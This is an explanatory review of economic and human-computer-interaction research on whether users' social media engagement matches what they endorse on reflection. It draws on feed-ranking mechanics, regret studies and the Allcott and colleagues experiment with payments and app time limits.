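# Evidence that users' social media engagement diverges from what they endorse

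## Engagement, endorsement and revealed preference

Social media are online platforms, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, where users interact and algorithms distribute material made mostly by users. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that social media had 5.24 billion active users worldwide in late 2025 and that a typical user spends more than two hours a day on them. Advertisers pay the companies for that attention, but this doesn't show whether users are glad to have given it, which economists and computer scientists have studied for much of the past decade.

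Engagement is the user activity a platform can observe, such as time spent, clicks, likes, replies, shares and return visits. Endorsement is what a person approves of on reflection. People can express it in a survey or through a choice they make in advance, such as deciding on Sunday how long to spend on Instagram on Monday. Platforms have enormous amounts of engagement data but know comparatively little about what users endorse.

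### How a platform ranks a feed

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that platforms rely on engagement because their broader goals are hard to use for ranking posts. A company may want its users to be happy and to come back next year, but neither goal helps a program decide which of several hundred posts to show a user first. Engagement provides immediate feedback on each post, such as whether the user clicked, liked or lingered, and users who engage are more likely to return.

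Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by how likely the user is predicted to engage with each item. The system first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions, based mainly on how the user and similar people responded to similar posts. The description that X (2026) published with the code of its For You feed lists fifteen such actions, from liking a post to reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results: score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. In a made-up example, a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. A friend's holiday photograph with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A provocative remark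 with a 3 percent chance of each scores 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33, so it ranks above the photograph. The system sorts by score, usually with adjustments so that one account does not fill the screen.

Engagement is therefore the main training target of such a feed, meaning the measured quantity that developers train a machine-learning system to increase, but it is seldom the only one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by platform staff and academics, reports that most large platforms rank primarily by predicted engagement but also give substantial weight to measures of an item's quality. The paper uses "engagement" more narrowly than most people do, for actions on a single item, and calls the decision to come back at all "retention". The distinction matters because a return visit the next morning is better evidence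 of approval than another minute of scrolling at midnight.

### The case for reading choices as preferences

Revealed preference is the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a radical version in 1938 that defined preferences by choices and dropped all reference to mental states. On that definition, someone who scrolls until two in the morning must have wanted to, so engagement cannot diverge from preference. Most economists instead treat a preference as something in a person's head and a choice as evidence about it, and that evidence can be misleading.

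According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, an essay on the idea of a "true preference", welfare economists before the 1980s broadly agreed that people's preferences were consistent, did not shift with irrelevant features of the situation, and were revealed by their choices, so choices could be used to measure how well off people were. Behavioural research since then has found systematic exceptions. Yet Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that platforms still build their models of users on the old assumption, like a party host who refills the potato chips because the guests emptied the bowl.

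There are still good reasons to assume that engagement reveals preference. A person who spends an hour on TikTok gives up an hour of sleep, work or company, whereas a person who tells a survey that they would like to use TikTok less gives up nothing, and may like how the answer sounds. Economists call such survey answers stated preferences, and they have traditionally been distrusted because giving them requires no sacrifice. Surveys also reach only a small fraction of users and items, while behavioural data cover nearly all of them. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records of more than half a million videos.

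People who return to social media every day for years presumably like something about it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) cite a figure of 3.8 billion social media users in 2020, a total that has since grown by more than a billion, and they grant that the "natural interpretation" of such heavy use is that people get a great deal out of it. Platforms' own experiments also support this interpretation. Several companies have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less. If ranking by predicted engagement simply filled feeds with things people hated, one would expect the users with chronological feeds to spend more time there and return more, at least eventually. However, the ordinary ranking in these experiments used quality measures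 as well as predicted engagement, and a feed can keep people on a platform longer than a chronological one without being the feed they would pick for themselves.

Anyone who thinks engagement is a misleading guide to users' preferences therefore needs to explain how it misleads, preferably with evidence that requires more of users than ticking a box in a survey. Users' reports of regret will not persuade a committed believer in revealed preference, and probably should not.

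### Putting a price on a free app

Economists can use people's choices to estimate how much they value something in money. For an ordinary product, they estimate willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for it. If that is more than the price, the difference is the buyer's gain, called consumer surplus. Facebook is free and its users already have it, so asking what they would pay for access makes little sense. *How much is social media worth?* (2018) instead measured willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give something up.

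People tend to answer hypothetical questions carelessly, so experimenters attach real money to them. In a common design, the participant names the smallest payment for which she would leave Facebook for a month, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she takes the money and leaves. Otherwise she keeps Facebook and gets nothing. Her best strategy is to name the true figure. Suppose the month is worth $40 to her. If she says $60 and the offer is $50, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says $20 and the offer is $30, she gives up something worth $40 for $30.

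The sums people ask for to give up social media tend to be large. In experiments that paid participants only if they actually gave up the service, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, found that the median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. Gross domestic product values goods mostly at the price people pay, so a free app adds little to it. An earlier version of the paper, by Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, concluded that digital goods had brought large gains in well-being that official statistics miss.

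This is better evidence than a count of hours, because participants are deciding about the month ahead rather than in the middle of a video, and they turn down cash. But the figure compares all of a person's use with none of it, so it can be high even when some of the use is unwelcome. Suppose the first half hour a day, with messages from family and news of friends, is worth $60 a month to someone, and the next ninety minutes make her lose sleep that she values at $12 a month. She would ask for $48 to quit, and you couldn't tell from that amount that she would have liked to stop after half an hour.

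### Three ways behaviour and endorsement can part

People may use an app for longer than they want to, see items in their feed that they do not value, or use a product that they wish nobody had. Critics of social media can easily conflate these complaints, but they have different causes, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

Economists say people have a self-control problem when they consume more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. For example, someone opens Instagram at eleven, meaning to look for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at half past twelve. She may have enjoyed every post, but beforehand she would have chosen to stop earlier. The definition doesn't settle which choice was right, since at eleven she may not have known how funny the videos would be. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly side with the earlier self by treating the forward-looking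 self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

Commitment devices help to resolve the conflict between what users do and what they say they want. These are tools people adopt to restrict their own later choices, such as an app time limit that is hard to override. Someone who expected to stop at the right time anyway would gain nothing from such a limit and might be worse off if an urgent message arrived. So when people set one voluntarily, and especially when they give up money to keep it, they show through their actions that they endorse less use. This is the best answer to the objection that people can easily say they want to use an app less without meaning it. The evidence is imperfect, because people in a study may adopt a device to please the experimenter or because they misunderstand it, a possibility Allcott and colleagues address in defending their own experiment. It can also miss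 people who wrongly believe they will stop on time tomorrow and so see no need for a limit.

Habit differs from temptation, though everyday talk of "addiction" mixes the two. Habit formation means that use today raises the desire to use tomorrow, which does not by itself show a mistake. Someone who takes up the violin or joins a running club also finds that each week makes the next more attractive, and may have started for that reason. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described a consumer who foresees how present use will change later wants and takes this into account when deciding to consume. Allcott and colleagues set up a more general model, which reduces to Becker and Murphy's when a person feels no temptation and pays full attention to the habit.

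A habit can do harm if people have self-control problems or ignore how today's use affects what they will want tomorrow. When someone gives in to temptation and overuses an app tonight, the habit makes it more tempting tomorrow, which worsens the self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues therefore use "digital addiction" only for habit formation combined with self-control problems. If people keep using an app less after a paid break from it, that shows they had a habit, but not whether they minded having it.

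Users sometimes engage with posts they do not value, even when they spend no more time on the app than they intended. For example, a user might read two strangers' argument about parking to the end and feel slightly worse. The platform records ninety seconds of attention, and its ranking model becomes more likely to show him similar arguments. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, calls this rubbernecking, after drivers who slow down to stare at a crash. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described something similar in 2018, in a remark that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He said that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it.

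Any feed will contain some posts that users regret seeing, so the concern is whether ranking selects for them. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that it does, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more uniform across people than considered judgements, and so easier to predict, which means a system that optimises for predictable behaviour will lean towards whatever triggers them. This argument describes a mechanism, and the size of the effect remains an empirical question. The answer also depends on what researchers ask. A reader may dislike a report from a war and still be glad to have seen it, so "Was this worth your time?" comes closer to measuring endorsement than "Did you like this?"

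Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for a situation in which people would prefer that a product did not exist, but use it because abstaining while others use it is worse. For example, a student might join Instagram because everyone in her hall of residence arranges their evenings there, even though she would rather that none of them had it and that people knocked on doors. With invented numbers again, her social life might be worth 10 to her if the app did not exist, 6 if she and everyone else used it, and 2 if everyone used it except her. She joins because 6 is more than 2, but she is still worse off than if the app did not exist.

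She has no self-control problem, and she may find nothing to object to in her feed. A time limit on her phone would not help, because she wants other people to change what they do. Her choice correctly reveals that she prefers 6 to 2, but it cannot reveal how she values 10, which was never on offer. Not every popular platform is such a trap. More users also make an app more useful to those who enjoy it, and Bursztyn and colleagues expect a platform's early members to be mostly people who are better off because it exists. Those who join later are trapped if being left out would be bad enough for them.

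Ordinary willingness to accept misses this because it compares 6 with 2 and gives a positive value of 4. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) trace the error to the standard measure taking everyone else's use as given. This explains how American college students could demand money to leave TikTok on their own and yet, on average, be willing to pay to have it switched off for their whole campus.

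## What people say about their own use

In April 2020 Allcott and colleagues asked 1,933 American adults how they felt about their smartphone use over the previous three weeks. About 57 percent said they had used their phone too much, and on average they would have liked to use it 34 percent less. Forty-two percent said they had used it the right amount, and 0.5 percent said too little. Participants spent about five and a half hours a day on their phones, so a 34 percent cut would free nearly two hours a day for someone with average use.

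Participants most wanted to cut back on Facebook. The average desired reduction, which includes people content with their use, was 22 percent. Participants also wanted to spend less time on Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube, web browsers, games, video streaming and messaging. They were happy with the time they spent on email, news and maps, and wanted to spend slightly more on music and podcasts.

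Most participants nevertheless thought their phone made their life better, and only 19 percent thought it made their life worse. So at least 38 percent wanted to use their phone less without believing it made their life worse, as one would expect if the first half hour of a day's use is worthwhile but the last is not. But only 23 percent were moderately or very interested in setting time limits on their apps, and 34 percent were not interested at all. Some may have thought they could cut down without limits, but it is also easier to say that one uses a phone too much than to want a tool that restricts it.

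Allcott and colleagues recruited these people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, so they were not a random sample of Americans. All had Android phones and agreed to install an app that recorded their screen time. They were younger, better educated and more often female than the population. The advertisements did not mention phones or social media, so they should not have especially attracted people who were unhappy with either. The researchers also excluded people who already used another app to limit their phone use, which probably lowered the share of dissatisfied users a little. The coronavirus pandemic does not seem to have created the wish to cut back. Although 88 percent of participants said it had increased their phone use, they wanted a slightly larger cut when they answered the same question about 2019.

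### Asking about one session at a time

A question about three weeks of use covers hundreds of visits, some welcome and some not. Several researchers have therefore asked people about single sessions, usually with short questions that pop up on their phones.

Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, followed 45 American adults for two weeks. Their software logged 86,402 app uses and asked participants about 9,318 of them, at the start, middle or end of the use. Only the questions at the end asked how meaningful the time had been, and they produced 2,230 ratings on a seven-point scale. The 86,402 figure in the paper's abstract counts recorded app uses, and the evidence about what people thought of them is much smaller.

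A later study, *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024), examined what people did within apps. Seventeen American Android users said why they were opening an app before they used it, and software then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants looked back through the day's screenshots and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they regretted each session. They rated 3,946 sessions across all kinds of app. For 664 sessions on Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit, the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to sort 34,313 screenshots by activity, such as messaging, reading comments or viewing recommended posts. On a test set, the model's labels matched those of human coders about 79 percent of the time. The researchers excluded X because even the human coders often could not tell its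 recommended feed from its feed of followed accounts.

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) gave 21 participants a short survey as they left an app. The participants, mostly undergraduates at one university, used social media for more than an hour or two a day. They rated 1,445 sessions in a week while wearing cheap smartwatches, which the researchers hoped would help them predict regret before a session began.

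Studies with 17 or 21 participants are too small to show how common regret is among Americans, let alone among users worldwide. In the smartwatch study, one person supplied about 17 percent of the sessions. Such small studies are better suited to comparing a person's sessions with one another. Ahmed and colleagues found that stable differences between people accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in regret. The rest came from the same people regretting some sessions more than others.

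### Why intention matters more than duration

Regret comes from comparing what someone did with what they think they should have done, so a short session can cause more regret than a long one. Someone who opens Instagram to check a restaurant's opening hours and stays for twenty minutes may well regret it, while someone who plans to watch an hour of YouTube and does so may not.

In the smartwatch study, participants reported whether they had spent less or more time than they intended when the session started. Their answers predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When Ahmed and colleagues put both into the same model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18, while the one for intention only fell to 0.72. Session length therefore added little to the prediction once the model included whether people had overrun.

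There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. First, participants reported the overrun and the regret moments apart in the same survey, and feeling bad about a session may lead someone to remember having meant to stop earlier. Second, the overrun is the time spent compared with the time planned, so it partly measures duration and unsurprisingly accounts for much of what duration could explain.

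The screenshot study avoids the first problem, because participants gave their reason for opening the app before they used it. They most regretted sessions they had begun with no specific goal, followed by those meant for browsing social media, then entertainment and information, then communication. They least regretted sessions meant for getting things done. The evidence supports the claim that intention matters more than duration, but duration still predicted regret after Guo and colleagues took account of the person's intention and what they did in the app.

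What people give up to use social media also seems to affect how they feel afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues found that participants regretted sessions between midnight and ten in the morning more than daytime ones, even after allowing for the night sessions being longer. The likely reason is that phone use was cutting into sleep. Participants also tended to regret social media more when they turned to it straight from a work app, as the researchers had expected, but the effect was too weak to rule out chance. In interviews, several participants said they had opened an app to put off a task and had known at the time that they were doing so.

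Regret is hard to detect from records of use, because the records don't directly show people's intentions. Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict from phone data recorded before a session whether the person would regret it more than usual. For people whose data the model had never seen, it could tell a regretted session from another one about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training the model on a random 70 percent of each person's sessions and testing it on the rest raised this to 73 percent, and adding smartwatch data raised it to 74. Platforms have richer data, including which posts people saw and where those posts came from.

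### Scrolling and messaging

People consistently rate passive browsing worse than talking to someone. In the 2018 study, participants rated how meaningful their phone use was on a seven-point scale. They rated browsing social media 0.67 points lower than productive use, and entertainment 0.56 points lower, while communication scored about the same as productive use. Using the phone out of habit rather than for a specific purpose was rated another 0.68 points lower, so habitual social media browsing scored about 1.35 points below deliberate productive use.

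People value some activities within an app more than others. When Lukoff and colleagues asked people what they were doing on Facebook, 54 percent of the answers were browsing and 25 percent were communicating. Total minutes on Facebook therefore combine browsing, which people mostly don't value, with communicating, which they mostly do. Guo and colleagues found that their participants most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or on comments, and least regretted searching and messaging. Participants also regretted viewing recommended posts more than posts from accounts they followed. After accounting for what people did, why they came and how long they stayed, the researchers found no clear evidence that regret depended on which app people used.

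One explanation is that people value messages more. A participant in the screenshot study said she almost never regretted contact with someone she knew, because it felt meaningful. A second explanation is that people choose to send a message but don't ask for recommended posts, which several participants described as "random", and they find it harder to justify time they never decided to spend. If so, someone could enjoy each recommended video and still regret the half hour spent watching them.

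An app's layout can divert people from what they opened it to do. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) studied which features of social media apps people regret using. They found that people get sidetracked by recommendations placed next to a feature they use on purpose, such as the suggested posts beside Instagram's search box. Short items, such as Facebook's videos, tempt people to watch "just a bit more". Guo and colleagues found that Instagram sessions also tended to drift, starting with messages and posts from followed accounts and shifting after about a minute towards recommended posts from strangers. When people opened a social media app to communicate, only 37 percent of the screenshots showed them messaging.

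This drift added very little regret. Average regret was 2.87 for sessions in which people came to communicate and did only that, 3.02 for sessions in which they came to communicate and also did other things, and 3.95 for sessions in which they came to browse. Perhaps people who have answered a friend's message feel that the visit was worthwhile and forgive the scrolling that followed. These averages do not fit the simple story in which apps draw people away from what they came to do and people resent it.

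They also do not prove that recommended posts cause the regret. People scroll when they are bored or avoiding something, and they might regret that time whatever they did with it. Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by accounting for stated intentions, and a larger share of recommended posts was still associated with more regret. But "no specific goal" covers many states of mind, and nobody in the study was randomly assigned to a different feed. The regret over comments also suggests that recommendation is only part of the problem, since other users write the comments and people choose to open them. In the 2020 survey, messaging apps were also among those people wanted to use less, though someone can be glad of nearly every conversation and still think she spends too long on them.

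### How much the answers can bear

People's answers depend partly on the question, as a believer in revealed preference will point out, but some changes of wording make little difference. Lukoff and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook in which people gave very similar answers whether they were asked about doing something meaningful, doing something useful or wasting time. Meaning and regret are less closely related. In the smartwatch study the correlation between them was only −0.18, and people frequently found a session meaningless but did not regret it. Some of Lukoff and colleagues' interviewees valued meaningless phone use as a small escape from a bad situation. A high rating for regret is therefore better evidence that someone does not endorse the time they spent than a low rating for meaning, which is weak evidence.

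People complain about their phone use selectively, which suggests they aren't complaining only because everyone does. They want less Facebook but are content with maps, and they regret some visits to Instagram but not others. Their regret is also moderate, averaging 3.46 in the smartwatch study, a little below the midpoint of the scale. A subtler norm, that scrolling is a waste and keeping up with friends is virtuous, could still produce much of the pattern in these studies, and the ratings can't rule that out. But the norm doesn't seem to be only about hard work. When Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) asked people what they would have liked to do instead of the phone use they regretted, the answers tended to be rest, company and the outdoors rather than work.

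People act on what they say about their own use. Hiniker, Hong and colleagues (2016) built *MyTime*, a phone tool that let users set time limits on apps and reminded them of their goals. Over two weeks, its 23 users spent 21 percent less time on the apps they considered a poor use of time. In the 2020 study, the participants who had most wanted to cut down tended to set stricter limits when the researchers gave them a way to do so, which suggests that their survey answers were not idle talk.

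One objection is that people who feel regret in the evening have already had the fun and now see only the downsides. A German diary study, described in StudyFinds' *Why Some People Can Close The Laptop* (2026), gives this some support. It followed 900 adults for two weeks, more than half of whom had risky or pathological habits in gaming, social media, pornography or online shopping. On days when they felt more tempted than usual, they spent longer online, got more pleasure and relief from it, and neglected more of the other things they had to do. A question about regret mostly measures the neglect, so regret should not be treated as a full account of what a session was worth. The evening judgement can still be right, though, and the smartwatch study found plenty of regret even when it surveyed people within minutes of a session.

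### Do people overestimate their own addiction?

The most direct challenge to people's reports comes from a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, described in Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026). The first part of the study surveyed American adults who used Instagram. About 2 percent had symptoms that would put them at risk of addiction on a standard questionnaire, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, but 18 percent agreed at least somewhat that they felt addicted. Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll* reports 380 participants, which means roughly 8 people had the symptoms and 68 felt addicted. Those who felt more addicted also reported less control over their use and more failed attempts to change it.

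In the second part, an experiment, some participants spent about two minutes reading a warning from the US Surgeon General that frequent, excessive use is addictive and thinking about their own "addictive" use of Instagram. Others answered the same questions without that introduction. The first group felt less in control, blamed both themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut back.

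This is a reason to be wary of any survey that mentions addiction and then asks people how well they control their phone use. It also shows that people's memories of trying and failing to stop depend on how they are thinking about their use, so a count of failed attempts is poor evidence of a self-control problem. The question Allcott and colleagues asked about ideal use did not mention addiction, and it told participants that some people were happy with their use or wanted more. But it first mentioned people who use their phones too much, and the same survey included sixteen questions about symptoms, some of them adapted from an earlier Bergen scale. On those questions, 41 percent of participants reported often or always having at least one of nine more serious symptoms. That figure is much higher than 2 percent mainly because one frequent symptom was enough to count.

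People in the Instagram study overestimate how much their use resembles a clinical disorder. But people can want to spend less time on an app, or regret last night's session, without having a disorder. The researchers think that most people who want to cut down are dealing with habits, which can outlast the reasons people formed them and conflict with their other goals. If so, someone who wrongly calls herself an addict may still be right that she opens Instagram more often than she would like.

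## The 2020 experiment with payments and time limits

Giving people a way to use their phones less and watching what they do is a firmer test than asking them whether they use their phones too much. Allcott and colleagues did this with the Americans who had answered their survey in April 2020, and published the results in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. They paid some participants to use their phones less for three weeks, to test for habit formation, and gave some a tool for setting their own time limits, to test for self-control problems.

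### The design

The researchers measured time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these apps, nearly half of their phone use. Because web browsers are included, the results cover somewhat more than social media. Phone Dashboard, an app built for the study, recorded every five seconds which app was open, so the measurements do not depend on participants' memory.

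Participants answered four surveys three weeks apart, and Phone Dashboard went on recording for six weeks after the last one. At the second survey, on May 3, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants money to use the six apps less. In an independent draw, they gave a random 60 percent the tool for setting limits, so some people got both treatments and some got neither. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who stayed to the end. About 6 percent dropped out after learning which treatments they had, at similar rates in every group.

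### Paying people to use less

If the apps are habit-forming, people who cut back for three weeks should want them less afterwards, and their use should stay lower after the payments end. If they are not, use should return to normal at once.

Participants in the payment group could earn $50 for each hour they cut their average daily use below a benchmark, up to $150. The researchers measured use over 20 days, so this came to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. The benchmark was the participant's earlier average, rounded up to a whole hour. Someone who had averaged two hours and twenty minutes would therefore have earned about $33 without changing anything, but could still have earned another $2.50 for each hour they gave up.

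While the payments lasted, the group spent 56 minutes a day less on the apps than people without the payments, or 39 percent less. The group still spent 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The last estimate is the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 18 minutes.

People gave up more than a third of their time on these apps for $2.50 an hour, which suggests that they place a low value on much of it. That doesn't show they were making a mistake, because someone can sensibly spend an hour on something worth $2 to them when nobody is offering more. The lingering reduction also doesn't show what kind of habit was involved. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have learned something during the paid weeks and then gradually forgotten it, or that online friendships may have lapsed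 from neglect.

The researchers announced the payments three weeks early to test whether people act on what they know about their own habits. Becker and Murphy's far-sighted consumer knows that scrolling now will make her want to scroll more later. If she will soon be paid to use social media less, she should start cutting back at once to make the paid weeks easier.

Participants understood the habit well. They predicted that the payments would cut their use by an average of 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and that some of the reduction would continue after the payments ended. If anything, they expected it to last longer than it did. But they hardly acted on this knowledge during the three-week wait for the payments to start, when the payment group used the apps only 5 minutes a day less than the others. Most of that difference came early in the wait, whereas people preparing for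 the payments should have cut back more as the start date approached. The group had also been using the apps slightly less just before the announcement, so part of the difference was probably due to chance. In the second half of the wait, the difference was about 2 minutes, or 12 percent of the 16 minutes that the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes the habit fully into account.

Economists call this projection bias, which means choosing as if one's future wants will resemble one's present ones. It is a problem for the view that choices fully reveal what people think is good for them. These people's predictions show they knew the apps were habit-forming, but an observer who saw only their behaviour would conclude that they did not.

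### Letting people limit themselves

The time limits were a commitment device, and the researchers offered no reward for using them. Participants in the limit group could set a daily limit for each app on their phone. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and one minute before the time ran out, then closed the app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so participants could not loosen it while using the app.

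Most participants could "snooze" a limit to get extra time. The researchers randomly assigned them to wait 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes for it. A fifth group could not snooze. Anyone could switch the limits off permanently, and about 4 percent did.

Access to the limits cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. The reduction was 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and still 19 minutes in the final week. The final week came nine weeks after a survey had guided participants through setting their limits, so novelty or confusion probably did not cause the reduction.

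About 89 percent of the group set a binding limit at some point, and 78 percent had one in the final three weeks. The researchers counted a limit as binding if it would have cut even a little of the person's use on any day before the treatments began, so a loose limit could qualify. A more informative measure is how much of their earlier use participants' limits would have removed, which averaged 53 minutes a day, including 20 minutes on Facebook. The actual cut was less than half of that, mainly because people snoozed the limits. Overriding a limit they had set in advance is what one would expect of people with self-control problems, although some no doubt had a good reason on the day.

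To find out how much people valued the limits, the researchers gave the limit group a list of choices between keeping the limits for another three weeks and losing them in exchange for money. The payment started at $20 and fell with each choice. Someone who took $6 but kept the limits at $4 valued them at about $5. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58 percent would give up at least some money, and 20 percent would give up more than $10.

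The sacrifice was mostly hypothetical. The researchers carried out the choices of only about one participant in 500, selected at random in advance, and participants did not know who had been selected. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, though a weaker one than if every choice had counted. The average sacrifice was also small, about 20 cents a day, though someone without a self-control problem should pay nothing.

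### Underestimated use and displaced time

People slightly underestimated how much they would use social media. The researchers told participants who had neither treatment their recent average time on the six apps, then asked them to predict their use over the following weeks. A randomly chosen prediction earned $1 or $5 if it fell within 15 minutes of the truth. These participants underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6 minutes a day, or about 4 percent, and they did so in every survey. The larger reward did not change the average prediction, so the error was probably not just careless answering. Someone who underestimates her use by 6 minutes a day can still foresee most of her overuse.

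The limits reduced total screen time by less than the 22 minutes a day they cut from the six apps. Participants with limits spent 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps, which offset roughly half of that reduction. They also reported using the six apps about 4 minutes a day more on other devices, such as laptops, though that estimate is uncertain. Subtracting both increases leaves a reduction of about 6 minutes a day.

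Whether that makes the limits a failure depends on what people wanted from them. Judging by the baseline survey, someone who blocks Facebook after half an hour and then listens to a podcast has probably done what she wanted. But a person who moves from Instagram to a game has probably just replaced one tempting app with another. The researchers did not record enough about how people felt about the replacement time to tell these cases apart.

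The payments, by contrast, did not detectably increase participants' use of other apps, and participants who received them also reported spending about 8 minutes less per day on the six apps on other devices. Allcott and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

### Effects on reported addiction and well-being

Both treatment groups felt their phone use had moved closer to what they wanted. When asked again how much they would ideally change it, the payment group wanted a cut about 9 percentage points smaller than people without payments did, and the limit group wanted one about 5 points smaller. Both groups were less likely to say they used their phones longer than intended, lost sleep because of them or used them mindlessly. These answers may be biased, because participants knew which treatment they had received and could guess its purpose.

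Effects on well-being were much smaller. The researchers combined seven questions about happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression, concentration, distraction and sleep into one index. The payments raised it by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between people). The limits raised it by 0.04, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The result for the payments also weakens after adjusting for the number of outcomes the researchers tested, as the chance of a false positive rises from under 3 percent to about 9 percent.

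The gain of 0.09 came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment measurably changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. In a 2026 summary of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues compare the gain with what people get from psychological treatments, including self-help therapy, and put it at between a quarter and two-fifths as large. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, which had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks, also found a gain of 0.09.

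People can want to use apps less without expecting to be happier, so a small effect on happiness does not undermine the evidence that they wanted to do so. The limits also made people more likely to say that their phone improved their life, even though they used it less. The payments did not have this effect. One possible reason for the difference is that people chose the limits themselves and could set them for the apps they liked least.

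### Did people want limits, or want to please?

Participants might have set limits because researchers offered them the option. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) found strong evidence of this sort of problem among 1,248 members of an American gym. They asked each member to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited the gym at least a given number of times in four weeks. The conditional payment offered no financial advantage, so choosing it looks like a way of forcing oneself to exercise. Even so, 64 percent of members chose it when the target was 8 visits, and 49 percent when it was 12.

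The researchers then offered the same members $80 if they went to the gym *less* often than the target. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, and about half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. People with a self-control problem have no reason to take both. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many members were choosing carelessly, or liked saying yes to the researchers' offers. When the researchers warned some members that people tend to overestimate how often they will go, demand for the contracts to exercise more fell.

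Random mistakes do not cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. Suppose 5 percent of people want a contract and 10 percent of all choices are errors. Nine in ten of the people who want the contract accept it, which is 4.5 percent of everyone. One in ten of the people who don't want it accept by mistake, which is another 9.5 percent. In total, 14 percent accept, nearly three times as many as want to. Uptake of a contract that few people want will therefore look too high even if nobody is trying to please the researchers.

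Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why this objection applies less to their experiment. One is that gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas phone users set limits repeatedly and lived with them for twelve weeks. Someone who agreed to limits out of politeness could have loosened them the next day. However, a limit stays in place until someone changes it, so some of the 78 percent with binding limits at the end may have just left them alone. I put more weight on the fall in use, which lasted through weeks without survey questions about limits.

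Their second reason uses a method that Carrera and colleagues themselves favour. Before the payments began, participants said how large a fixed sum they would accept instead of the offer of $2.50 an hour. Suppose a participant expects to cut 20 hours over the three weeks and so earn $50. If she has no self-control problem, the offer is worth less than $50 to her, because she gives up 20 hours that she values at between nothing and $2.50 each. At an average of $1.25 an hour, she loses $25 of enjoyment and gains $25 overall. If she turns down a fixed $40, she must value being pushed to use the apps less at $15 or more.

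Random errors in these valuations can go in either direction, so they tend to cancel out in the average, but a general wish to look disciplined would not. By this measure, Allcott and colleagues found that people perceived even larger self-control problems in themselves than the limits implied. About 24 percent of participants said they had wanted the payments as an incentive to use their phones less, even if that meant receiving less money, though the survey had mentioned this motive before they chose.

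The remaining reason is that participants' answers were consistent with each other. People who set tighter limits also tended to value the limits and the payments more, report more symptoms of addiction and want to cut their use by more. Participants might give consistent answers to please the researchers, but the gym members studied by Carrera and colleagues had similar reasons to please, and their answers showed little connection of this sort. The objection probably explains some of the demand for limits, but it would be surprising if it explained most of it.

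### Who took part, and why so few already used limits

Only 5 percent of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, which is odd if most people value limits. Allcott and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people did not know about the available tools, that the tools were too easy to evade, and that the experiment exaggerated demand for limits.

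The experiment's set-up probably increased its effect. The surveys asked people what limits they would like and then encouraged them to enter those limits, and the researchers expect that only making the tool available would have had a smaller effect. Fewer than a quarter of participants had shown much interest in limits beforehand, yet 89 percent set binding ones. Allcott and colleagues note that most phones and platforms now include tools for limiting use, but that people rarely use them, partly because they are deep in settings menus. Someone who values limits at 20 cents a day may well not bother to look for them. Most built-in phone tools also let the user override a limit immediately.

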